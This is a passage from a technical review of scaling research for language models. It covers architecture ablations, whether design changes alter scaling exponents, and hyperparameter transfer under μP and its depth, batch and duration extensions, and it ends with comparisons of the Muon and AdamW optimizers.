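Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains from separate changes multiply, so that two changes that reduce compute by factors of 1.4 and 1.2 would together reduce it by a factor of about 1.7. They ran *ablations*, replacing one component of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The newer position encoding reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and the newer activation function by 1.17. Moving normalization from after each sublayer to before it reduced compute by a factor of 1.87, and a simpler form of normalization by a further 1.09. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

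If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the fitted curves give a factor of 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying the gains predicts a factor of 21.7, while the fitted curves give 7.9. Nearly all of this second shortfall comes from the step between the two transformers, because the 21.7 includes the overestimated factor of 3.55.

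The size of the shortfall depends on the method of measurement. Measured from individual training curves, the modern transformer's gain over the retro one is 2.7 instead of 1.33, much closer to 3.55 but still below it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a design work best together, so an old component does more harm in a modern transformer than in its original design. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. Ablations would then overstate each component's contribution. A developer who plans to combine several changes should fit a ladder to the combination, since multiplying published gains could overstate the result by a factor of two or more.

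### When the best design depends on scale

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had reached the opposite conclusion about exponents in 2017, that better architectures shift the curve without making it steeper. They trained models on successively larger shares of a dataset, searching for the best model size for each, and plotted the error against the amount of data. For word-level language models, two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and another type of recurrent network all had exponents within about 1% of 0.0656, though the four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% worse than the two-layer ones at every data size. In speech recognition, two quite different designs shared an exponent of 0.299. The researchers concluded that developers could therefore look for new architectures using small datasets.

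The two studies are compatible. Hestness and colleagues' language models were all recurrent networks, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared a recurrent network with transformers. The Baidu curves also show loss against data, not compute, and one design can learn as much from each example as another while needing more arithmetic. When large runs deviated from the power law, the Baidu researchers took it as a sign of poor settings and tuned further, which usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible debugging, but it makes the largest runs weaker evidence that the exponent had stayed the same.

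Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared a much wider range of designs. They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best design changed with scale. These are the pretraining losses of four of them:

| Model size | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolution | Performer |
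|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.44 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 2.23 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 2.16 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.75 | not reported |

The Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, mixes convolutions (filters that combine neighbouring tokens) with attention. It was slightly ahead of the standard transformer at the smallest size and clearly behind at the largest, where it also used about 12% more compute per forward pass. The lightweight convolution model began level with the transformer and then almost stopped improving. The Performer, which approximates attention with less compute, was behind from the start and fell further behind. Designs close to the standard transformer mostly scaled like it, while more radical ones tended to scale worse. Tay and colleagues advise caution before committing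 an expensive run to an architecture that drastically changes attention.

Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each design's results. For loss against compute, the standard transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54, compared with 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer and 0.25 for the Performer. These slopes are not equivalent to the exponents in the one-variable law, because the lines have no irreducible term and every model trained for the same number of updates, so the larger ones were not at their best split between parameters and data. One bad point can also distort a slope. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, had a slope of only 0.23, partly because its largest model had a worse loss than the next size down. Tay and colleagues say that they scaled that model poorly and that readers should take the result "with a pinch of salt".

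Changing the architecture can also change the exponent outside language modelling. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), a review, cites models of the forces between atoms, which scale differently when the symmetries of the physical problem are built into their design. It also describes experiments on artificial languages with a nested structure, where convolutional networks scale faster than transformers because their local, repeated filters match that structure. So the exponent may depend on how well the architecture fits the data, and one architecture won't necessarily have the better exponent on all data.

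### Changes of width and depth

A developer can also make a smaller architecture change by giving the large model a different ratio of width to depth from the small ones. To study such changes, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues released 22 transformers in *Gemstones*. The models have 50 million to 2 billion parameters, widths from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80 layers, and each was trained on 350 billion tokens. They had to write their own compute formula because 6ND is inaccurate for very wide or very narrow models and would have favoured some shapes over others.

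Deeper models reached a lower loss at equal compute, but wider models tended to do better at equal training time. Wider models had this advantage because the software the researchers used splits wide layers across chips more efficiently than it handles many successive layers. The training-time result therefore depends on their hardware and software, and might not hold with a different setup.

Changing a model's shape seems mostly to shift the loss curve. The lowest losses in the Gemstones suite closely follow a single power law, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) estimates its exponent at about 0.052 for the whole loss. Chen and colleagues found that a ladder of deeper models had a constant gain of 1.08 over a standard ladder, and that making the models even deeper brought no further benefit.

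The rule for choosing model size is much less robust. McLeish and colleagues fitted the exponent with which the best number of parameters grows with compute, and the answer varied with the runs they included:

| Runs used in the fit | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| All checkpoints | 0.458 |
| First 100 billion tokens only | 0.499 |
| After 120 billion tokens only | 0.799 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 |
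| Learning rate lowered to zero before measuring | 0.597 |

Fitting the two-variable law instead gave steadier values, between 0.63 and 0.75, but these disagree with most of the values above. All these fits used the same models, so a new architecture whose model-size exponent differs from a published value by 0.1 may not scale differently.

### Could poor tuning explain the differences?

Poor settings that raise every run's reducible loss by the same fraction only shift the curve. The curve becomes steeper if the settings hurt small models most, as in Porian and colleagues' runs, and flatter if they hurt large models most. A new design can therefore seem to scale better because the settings used for the older design get worse as models grow, or seem to scale no better because it was trained with settings taken from another design that don't suit it.

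Chen and colleagues observed the second of these errors when they studied a small change to the transformer that normalizes the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of the first group. With each design tuned separately, the gain over a standard transformer rose from 1.12 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 1.25 at 10²⁰. When they gave the modified design the standard transformer's settings, its loss rose by only 0.0078 at one of the smaller sizes, but the improvement in the exponent disappeared across the series of model sizes. From that comparison alone, they would have classed the change as a constant gain.

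A second variant, which also adds layers partway through training, raised the gain from 1.30 to 1.55 over the same range. These figures imply exponents only about 2% and 4% larger than the standard transformer's, so Chen and colleagues' case depends on careful tuning. They tuned every design, including the standard one, in two rounds, then fitted the ratio of tokens to parameters and the learning-rate rule for each. Scaling the other settings as well changed the standard transformer's results by at most 3% in compute. An undertuned baseline is therefore unlikely to explain the differences in exponent, though it could still account for part of such small effects.

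They also found that the improvement from the first change became a constant gain when larger models grew only in width. The exponent therefore depends on both the architecture and the rule for enlarging it, so a developer who changes that rule for the target run can lose an advantage that was measured correctly on the ladder.

As a test, Chen and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model of the second variant with eight times the compute of the largest run in the ladder. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, that difference is equivalent to a factor of roughly 1.4 in compute, which is large compared with the 1.8-fold gain that Chen and colleagues report at this budget. The new design did better than forecast, but the 1.8-fold gain comes from comparing two fitted curves, and the standard transformer's curve is extrapolated to that budget.

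Forecasts for two designs can also be wrong in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues fitted separate scaling laws to ladders based on two open models, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3, and tested them on runs with up to ten times the compute. All four predictions were within 0.5% of the actual loss, but those for the Qwen3.5 design were 0.2% to 0.3% too high and those for the OLMo 3 design were 0.3% to 0.5% too low. A comparison based on these predictions would have understated the Qwen3.5 design's advantage by up to 0.8% in loss, or about 17% in compute if loss is proportional to C^(−0.05).

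Comparing two designs before training finishes can also mislead, because it could favour the one whose settings happen to speed up early progress. In a later set of runs, Wang and colleagues found that lower learning rates gave a lower loss for most of training, but a higher one ended with a lower loss once the learning rate had decayed.

The difference between LSTMs and transformers is much larger than these effects. Poor tuning alone could explain it only if it raised the LSTM's loss by about 0.17 more at 10¹⁷ FLOPs than at 10¹⁶. That is about 20 times the penalty Chen and colleagues measured for borrowed settings, but it is not impossible. When Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM with a published recommendation for dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), its loss was 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout. They removed dropout and tuned the learning rate,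 but kept the batch size and most other settings fixed. They acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. A study of acoustic models by Droppo and Elibol, which they cite, also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation. The exponents probably differ, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

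Tay and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because they trained all their designs with the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and number of updates, following a recipe that other researchers had developed for the standard transformer. The Performer's gap of 0.55 in loss at the second-largest size is probably too wide for tuning to close. But the Evolved Transformer trailed by only 0.06 at the largest size, and tuning the settings for it might have reversed that result.

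## Carrying training settings from small models to large ones

Tuning a full-size model costs too much, so developers tune a small one and use its settings for the large one, either unchanged or adjusted by a scaling rule. This is called *hyperparameter transfer*. Copying the learning rate unchanged can fail badly. In *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, Lingle (2024) trained standard transformers that differed only in width. The best learning rate was about 0.016 at width 128 and 0.008 at width 512, but only 0.00024 at width 2,048. The widest model ended with a loss of 2.57 at its own best rate and 7.25 at the narrowest model's best rate. Extrapolating from the first two widths would have given it a rate of about 0.004 and a loss of 2.90.

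With maximal update parametrization (μP), the best-known scaling rule, the optimal training settings stay nearly constant as width grows. The original theory covers only width, but later work has added rules for depth, weight decay, batch size and training length. An architecture change can break any of these rules.

### Why the best learning rate falls with width

Consider one output of a hidden layer,

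y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where n is the width. The weights start as random numbers with a typical size of 1/√n. Because their signs are random, the terms partly cancel, and y has a typical size of about 1 at any width.

The changes made by training don't cancel in this way. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so it moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η. The gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so the moves have signs that match the inputs (or all oppose them). For the same input or a similar one, all n changes therefore push y in the same direction:

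Δy ≈ η(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|) ≈ ηn × (average |x|).

If the learning rate η stays fixed as the width n grows, each update changes the layer's output by an amount proportional to n. Keeping that change the same size at every width requires η ∝ 1/n, which is the central μP rule for Adam.

Lowering one learning rate for the whole model doesn't solve the problem. The embedding table turns each token into a vector by looking up a single row, so there is no sum over the width, and its changes don't grow. A rate low enough for the hidden layers of a very wide model leaves the embeddings almost untrained. μP therefore treats each type of weight separately. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, give these rules for Adam:

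| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | constant | constant |
| Hidden layers | ∝ 1/n | ∝ 1/n |
| Output layer | ∝ 1/n² | ∝ 1/n |

μP starts the output layer with smaller weights because training aligns the signals that reach the layer with those weights, so their products add up instead of cancelling. Attention scores need a similar correction because each is the dot product of two vectors that become correlated during training. μP therefore divides each score by the vectors' dimension instead of the usual square root of the dimension.

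Qiu and colleagues show that the same short derivation works for other optimizers. They write down the first update from a single training example, calculate how much it changes the layer's output, and choose the learning rate that makes this change independent of width. The resulting learning rate scales as 1/n for some optimizers but not for Muon.

Suppose a proxy of width 256 trains best at a learning rate of 0.004, and the target is 16 times as wide, at 4,096. The learning rate for the hidden and output layers falls to 0.00025, while the embeddings keep 0.004. The standard deviation of the hidden layers' initial weights falls from 1/√256 = 0.0625 to 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.0156. If the inputs have an average size of 1, one update can change a hidden output by up to 256 × 0.004 ≈ 1.02 in the proxy and 4,096 × 0.00025 ≈ 1.02 in the target. Without the rule, the change in the target could reach 16.4.

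### The first test at scale

Yang and colleagues first compared transfer with direct tuning on a translation model with 40 million parameters. For the same compute, they could try 5 random combinations of settings on the model itself or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with transfer. When they carried the settings over without μP, training diverged.

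Their largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 as the target. The target had a width of 4,096, and the proxy had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer than the target. A random search on the proxy used 7% as much compute as training the target. With the transferred settings, the target reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, achieving the same improvement by adding compute would take about 1.6 times as much. On a set of benchmarks, the model did about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

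Yang and colleagues disclose two flaws in the comparison. The rerun used a different position encoding by mistake, and it ran in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas they switched the μP model to 32-bit after frequent divergences. Either difference could account for part of the gap. They also didn't try other settings on the 6.7-billion-parameter model, so the result shows that the transferred settings were good, but not that they were the best.

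Lingle later checked this for the learning rate, with models from 2 million to 10 billion parameters and widths from 128 to 8,192. When neighbouring rates in the search differed by a factor of 4, all four model sizes had the same best base rate (the rate before the width rule is applied). When they differed by a factor of 2, the best base rate was twice as high for the two larger models as for the smaller ones. Using the smallest model's best base rate at 10 billion parameters raised the loss by only 0.006, equivalent to about 6% in compute under the same power law.

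μP has since become common. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list several openly documented language models that use variants of it, and note that Meta tuned Llama 4 with an internal technique called MetaP.

### Adding layers

The width rules don't keep the best settings constant when a model gets deeper. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running signal, so the final signal is a sum of contributions from all L blocks. Depth rules shrink each contribution by a power of L:

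h_new = h_old + L^(−α) × F(h_old),

where F is the block's computation. If the contributions are independent, their sum grows as √L, and α = 1/2 keeps it constant. If they all point in the same direction, it grows as L, and α must be 1.

*Tensor Programs VI* (2023) proposes Depth-μP, which sets α = 1/2 and divides Adam's learning rate by √L. The derivation covers blocks with one layer of weights, but transformer blocks have at least two. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), Dey, Zhang and colleagues recommend α = 1, which they call CompleteP. They argue that with smaller α, the layers of a very deep model learn little more than linear adjustments to their starting behaviour, which wastes much of the benefit of depth.

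In tests on models with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens, the best learning rate and initialization stayed stable across depth only with α = 1. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than width-only μP when each model had its best shape, and 34.4% less when the models had 179 layers.

Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, found instead that the learning rate transferred across depth with both values of α, and that their largest model did slightly better with α = 1/2. They point out that Dey and colleagues' published code didn't follow the paper's rule for epsilon, a small constant in Adam that prevents division by zero. Dey and colleagues have since corrected the code, but it's unclear whether the error explains the disagreement.

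The rule for adjusting training settings with depth can affect conclusions about architecture. Dey and colleagues argue that the rule McLeish and colleagues used for their Gemstones models disadvantaged the deeper ones. With CompleteP, models only about ten times as wide as they are deep stay close to the best loss for their compute. Many developers have used a width-to-depth ratio of about 100, following Kaplan and colleagues, whose settings did not adjust for depth.

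### Does weight decay do most of the work?

At every step, AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. If μP divides η by 16 and λ stays the same, the weights decay 16 times more slowly. *Independent weight decay* avoids this by multiplying λ by 16, which keeps ηλ constant. Several groups found that learning rates transfer well only with the independent version. Kosson and colleagues investigated why and concluded that, for most of a long run, weight decay rather than μP's learning-rate rule stabilizes learning across widths.

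Their argument concerns the size of each update relative to the weights. Each update moves a weight by about η. If successive moves are roughly independent, each step adds about η² to the mean squared weight w², while decay removes about 2ηλw². The two balance when w² = η/(2λ), so the relative update settles at

η/w = √(2ηλ).

In the long run, the size of the relative updates depends only on ηλ, the product of learning rate and weight decay. Independent weight decay keeps this product the same at every width, so wide and narrow models end up with equal relative updates. This contradicts μP, which calls for relative updates √16 = 4 times smaller in a model 16 times as wide.

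The μP rule depends on updates lining up with a layer's inputs much better than the weights do. Kosson and colleagues measured this in Llama-style models and found that it held only briefly at the start of training. After that, a given relative change in the weights produced about the same relative change in the output at every width, so the right choice was to keep relative updates the same size across widths. Large batches help explain this, because each token's contribution to an update lines up with that token's input, but the contributions of other tokens mostly don't. With about a million tokens in a batch and a width of at most about 6,000, the other tokens' contributions dominate.

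On this account, μP's lower learning rate helps mainly by acting as extra warmup. It makes a wide model's first updates small relative to its weights, and the relative size of the updates grows as weight decay shrinks the weights. When Kosson and colleagues removed the width rule and added an exponential warmup instead, the learning rate still transferred well, although high rates were somewhat less stable. A longer linear warmup didn't work as well.

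*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) offers another explanation. Based on 16 ablations, it attributes μP's advantage mainly to the higher learning rate μP gives the embeddings. With only this change, transfer under the standard parametrization became about as good as under μP. The two explanations could both be right, since they concern different parts of the model. Either way, a developer can apply the 1/n rule correctly and still get poor transfer because of another setting.

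### Batch size and training length

A target run usually has a larger batch and many more tokens than its proxy. To adjust for batch size, Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as a random process in which each update combines a useful signal with noise, and choose settings that keep this process the same. If the batch size is multiplied by k, the learning rate and weight decay should both be multiplied by √k. For longer training at a fixed batch size, they found the best learning rate falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps.

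The paper's Complete(d)P rules combine these results with the rules for width and depth. In the table, r_w, r_d, r_b and r_t are the target's width, depth, batch size and number of training tokens divided by the proxy's.

| Setting | Multiply the proxy's value by |
|---|---|
| Output of each block | r_d^(−α) |
| Initial variance, hidden layers | 1/r_w |
| Initial variance, output layer | 1/r_w² |
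| Learning rate, embeddings | √(r_b/r_t) |
| Learning rate, hidden layers | (1/r_w) × r_d^(α−1) × √(r_b/r_t) |
| Learning rate, output layer | (1/r_w) × √(r_b/r_t) |
| Weight decay, hidden and output layers | r_w × √(r_b/r_t) |
| Adam's 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ | r_b/r_t |

The constants β₁ and β₂ control how long Adam averages past gradients. Suppose the target is 16 times as wide as the proxy, with 4 times the batch size and 100 times the tokens, and that α = 1. The hidden layers' learning rate η falls by a factor of 16 × 5 = 80, from 0.004 to 0.00005, and their weight decay λ rises by a factor of 3.2. The product ηλ therefore falls by a factor of 25, but the target makes 25 times as many updates, so the total decay over the run stays the same.

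Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the rules on one dataset with one learning-rate schedule, and they expect the batch rule to fail for very large batches. The rule for training length is the least settled. Marin used similar rules for its Delphi models, but with an exponent of 0.3 for tokens instead of 0.5. Between Delphi's reference length of 2.5 billion tokens and its largest run of 628 billion, an exponent of 0.3 divides the learning rate by about 5, and an exponent of 0.5 by about 16. Delphi used a different optimizer, so both exponents could be right. Marin's accurate loss forecast doesn't show that its exponent is right, because the small runs and the large one can follow the same predictable curve with settings that are slightly wrong at every size.

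Training length is also harder to handle in theory. *Tensor Programs V* compares wide models with an infinitely wide one trained for a fixed number of steps. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) explains that the infinite-width limit keeps changing if the number of steps also grows as width increases.

### Fitting a law to the best settings

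Developers can also measure the best learning rate in small runs and extrapolate it, much as they extrapolate the loss. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 120 billion tokens each. For each size they tried up to seven learning rates and fitted a parabola to the losses to locate the best one. They extended the loss curves to 500 billion tokens with a power law, which saved them from training that long. The result was

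best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35).

Increasing the parameters (N) tenfold lowers the best learning rate by a factor of about 1.7, and increasing the tokens (D) tenfold lowers it by a factor of about 2.2.

They then compared this law with an extended version of μP by training mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The models with the fitted learning rate scored higher on two multiple-choice benchmarks throughout training. This is evidence against that version of μP, but it combined rules from several papers for width, depth, weight decay and training length, and a fault in any one of them could have caused the result. The test was also easier for the fitted law, because it was fitted on models with up to 3 billion parameters and the first target had only 4 billion.

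Zhou and colleagues also tuned separate learning rates for the embeddings, the output layer, the router (which chooses the experts) and the remaining weights. In a 4-billion-parameter model, this gave almost the same loss as a single rate. This result is hard to reconcile with the 16 ablations, in which the embedding rate was important, and suggests that such findings depend on the rest of the training setup.

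Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, using μP to transfer the learning rate across width and a fitted law to extrapolate it across training length. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which took about 98 times the compute of all five proxy runs together. Searching over model size as well would have required nearly five times as much compute for the proxy runs. They left batch size out because the published laws conflict, with some tying the best batch size to compute and others to the number of tokens alone. Training was stable, but they did not train the full model at other learning rates, so they could not confirm that the predicted rate was the best.

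A fitted law describes the training recipe it was fitted on. After an architecture change, the developer has to fit it again or assume that the old exponents still apply. μP may need less new work because its rules are derived from the shapes of the weight matrices, but they apply only to components that the derivation covers.

### Architecture changes that break transfer

Lingle changed one part of a μP transformer at a time and searched for the best base learning rate at widths of 128, 512 and 2,048. The best rate still transferred across widths after most of the changes, including two newer activation functions, added bias terms, and *multi-query attention*, in which the attention heads share some of their computations to make the finished model faster. It also transferred with batches four times larger or smaller, using the square-root rule. The last column of this table shows how much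 the loss at width 2,048 rose when the model used the narrow model's best rate instead of its own.

| Change | Best rate, width 128 | Best rate, width 2,048 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0 |
| Trainable gains in normalization | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 0.052 |
| Standard weight decay | 0.0039 | 0.0156 | 0.033 |
| Standard attention scale | 0.0039 | 0.0156 | 0.030 |
| Lion optimizer | 0.0010 | 0.0039 | 0.008 |

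Trainable gains, the adjustable multipliers that follow each normalization step, caused the largest rise in loss, 0.052. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, offsetting that rise would take about 1.5 times the compute. This factor is larger than the 1.4-fold improvement that Qiu and colleagues measured for newer optimizers.

The failure with the standard attention scale is more surprising because Lingle's attention heads had the same size at every width. The standard scale and the μP scale therefore differed only by a constant factor, which in theory should not affect transfer. Transfer returned when Lingle used 32-bit arithmetic and averaged three runs, so numerical precision was probably part of the cause. For Lion, averaging three runs of the small model was enough to restore transfer, so the apparent failure may have been noise.

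Some components need their own rules. Query-key normalization, which many recent transformers use to keep attention scores in range, applies one set of weights to every attention head. A wider model usually has more heads, so more of them contribute to the gradient of these shared weights. The ordinary rule for normalization weights doesn't account for this, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues derived a separate one. Experts and routers in mixture-of-experts models also need new rules.

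Depth rules seem especially sensitive to the network's design. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) studies a transformer that adjusts the strength of each block's contribution during training. A Depth-μP-style correction made the best learning rate drift strongly with depth, and under μP-style width rules it also drifted slightly with width until the researchers derived new rules. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites an earlier result in which the best learning rate falls with depth L as L^(−3/2), so a network four times as deep needs one-eighth the learning rate. For image models, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that μP settings from a 12-layer proxy worked well for targets of similar depth but left a model with a much deeper section undertrained. That test also moved from a small image dataset to a much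 larger one, a change μP isn't meant to cover.

μP can still work on architectures that its theory doesn't cover. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models that mix transformer blocks with *state-space* blocks, which carry forward a running summary of the text. μP's theory doesn't cover state-space blocks, so other researchers had derived special rules for them. The team trained seven architectures at three widths. With plain μP, the best learning rate was the same at every width for all seven, but with the special rules it changed with width in all six that contained state-space blocks. Those rules assume that the running summary grows with the model and follows an exact update formula, whereas practical models keep its size fixed and use a simpler formula.

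The *coordinate check*, the usual diagnostic for μP, also failed to identify which rules would transfer. In this check, researchers train models of several widths for a few steps and see whether their internal signals stay the same size across widths. On the hybrids, every set of rules failed, including the one that transferred. However, most of the evidence comes from short runs with widely spaced learning rates, and on the smallest dataset the best rate for validation loss was a tenth of the best rate for training loss. Seo and colleagues' runs without weight decay were also too short to test Kosson and colleagues' explanation.

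Neither a derivation nor a coordinate check reliably predicts whether settings will transfer, so the developer has to test a new architecture directly by searching for the best learning rate at several widths. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) describes this test for three model families, with two runs for each combination of learning rate and width, and reports that the learning rate transferred in all three. The search takes little compute because it starts with models of only 0.5 million parameters, but it can't detect drift in the best learning rate that begins at much larger sizes.

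### Good transfer does not predict the loss

Reliable transfer removes one source of error from a loss forecast, but the forecast still requires training models of several sizes. In Lingle's baseline, the same base learning rate was best at all three widths, while the loss fell from 3.695 to 2.953 and then to 2.511. Yang and colleagues point out that transfer is useful only because the best settings stop changing long before the loss does. If the small model's loss had also stabilized, there would be no reason to train the large one. They could not explain why the settings stabilize so much sooner.

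Successful transfer of training settings also doesn't show that a new design is better. In Lingle's experiments, the settings transferred perfectly for models with multi-query attention. Their best loss was lower than the baseline's at width 128 (3.667 against 3.695) and at width 512 (2.940 against 2.953), but higher at width 2,048 (2.521 against 2.511). The last difference comes from single runs and may be noise, but the advantage at smaller widths had clearly disappeared.

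Mlodozeniec and colleagues saw a larger change of this kind. They tuned the settings separately for 13 types of component in a model with 50 million parameters. With the best shared settings, the same model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. When they transferred both sets of settings to a model with about 1.3 billion parameters, the advantage of separate tuning fell to about 1.3-fold. They don't know whether the separate settings transferred imperfectly or separate tuning helps larger models less.

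## Changing the optimizer between small and large runs

A new optimizer may change the loss curve, and it also needs its own rules for adjusting settings for larger models. The most important case is Muon, an alternative to AdamW. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used it. But researchers disagree about how much compute it saves. For models of about a billion parameters, published gains over AdamW range from a factor of 1.1 to about 2, and some researchers expect the gain to vanish in larger models.

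### From single parameters to whole matrices

AdamW scales each parameter's update separately. It divides the parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, estimated from an average of squared gradients, so each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate per step.

The parameters of a layer form a matrix, and so do their gradients. Any matrix G can be written as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold sets of perpendicular directions and Σ holds the strength of each direction, called its singular value. In a gradient matrix, a few directions are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon averages the gradients into a momentum matrix and sets all its singular values to about 1, which turns UΣVᵀ into UVᵀ. A direction a hundred times weaker than the strongest then gets an update about as large.

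Computing the exact decomposition at every update would be slow. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, approximate it by dividing the momentum matrix by its overall size and applying a polynomial five times, which changes each singular value x according to

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵.

A singular value of 0.01 becomes 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70, which is close enough to 1 in practice. A value of 0.0001 reaches only 0.05 after the same five steps.

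Shampoo keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, which record how the rows and the columns of the gradient vary together, and multiplies the gradient by inverse powers of both. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) show in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that without the averaging, Shampoo's update is exactly Muon's UVᵀ. SOAP uses the same two matrices to rotate the gradient into a basis where its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. SOAP needs much more memory than AdamW, while Muon needs less. Most Muon recipes combine two optimizers, using AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization weights.

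### Three measurements of the gain

Liu and colleagues at Moonshot, which develops Kimi, trained five dense models of different sizes with AdamW and with Muon. They chose AdamW's settings by grid search and reused them for Muon, after rescaling Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's. Muon reached the same loss with about 52% of the compute, a 1.9-fold gain in efficiency. The fitted laws for loss as a function of compute C were 2.506C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608C^(−0.054) for AdamW, which implies that the gain shrinks by about 8% with each tenfold increase in compute. After four such increases it would be about 1.4. But this trend depends on a difference of 0.002 between two rounded exponents, and the unrounded difference could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.003.

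In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, first posted in 2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues suspected that many of the large gains reported for new optimizers came from badly tuned baselines. Tuning only AdamW's learning rate in the widely copied GPT-3 recipe made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. The team tuned eleven optimizers separately for 12 combinations of model size and training length, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They then fitted a formula to the best settings and used it to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and the speedups from Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 times at the largest size.

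Qiu and colleagues used models with the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues' (the parameter counts look different because they include the vocabulary tables). They tuned each optimizer on the smallest model, then used μP to set the hyperparameters for larger models and scaled the weight decay inversely with width. This produced the steady gain of 1.4. When they instead kept the learning rate and weight decay constant across sizes, the gain shrank rapidly as the models grew.

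| | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 399 million to 1.5 billion | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 190 million to 1.4 billion |
| Tuning of AdamW | Grid search | One setting at a time, in 12 combinations of size and length | In stages, at the smallest size |
| Settings for Muon | AdamW's | Tuned separately | Tuned separately |
| Scaling rule | AdamW's rates, with matched update sizes | Fitted formula for each optimizer | μP, with weight decay ∝ 1/width |
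| Batch size (tokens) | 0.8 to 2.1 million | At least 0.4 million | 0.13 million |
| Tokens per parameter | 22 to 26 | 20 to 160, with some runs at 320 | 20 |
| Muon's gain | 1.9 | 1.4, falling to 1.1 | 1.4 at every size |

Several of these differences cannot explain why Wen and colleagues saw a decline and Qiu and colleagues did not. Both groups used models of the same shapes. Wen and colleagues used larger batches and mostly trained for longer, but larger batches tend to favour Muon over AdamW, and the gains in their smaller models grew with training length. They measured the gain as the extra tokens AdamW would need at the same model size, while Qiu and colleagues measured it as the extra compute AdamW would need along a series of growing models. This difference hardly matters, because with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, saving a factor of 1.4 in tokens at 20 tokens per parameter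 corresponds to saving a factor of about 1.4 in compute.

At the largest size, Muon's loss was below anything AdamW reached, so Qiu and colleagues had to estimate the gain by extending a straight line through the last two AdamW results. The real curve flattens, so the line overstates AdamW's performance, and the true gain at that size may be slightly larger than they estimated. The most likely remaining explanation is how the settings changed with model size.

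### Muon needs different scaling rules from Adam

For a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, μP gives these learning rates η:

Adam: η ∝ 1/d_in

Muon: η ∝ √(d_out/d_in)

In the hidden layers, the numbers of inputs and outputs grow together, so Muon's learning rate stays the same at every width, while Adam's falls as width increases. Adam's changes add up across the width, but Muon's update has singular values of about 1, so with a learning rate of η it can't stretch any input by a factor of much more than η, however wide the layer is.

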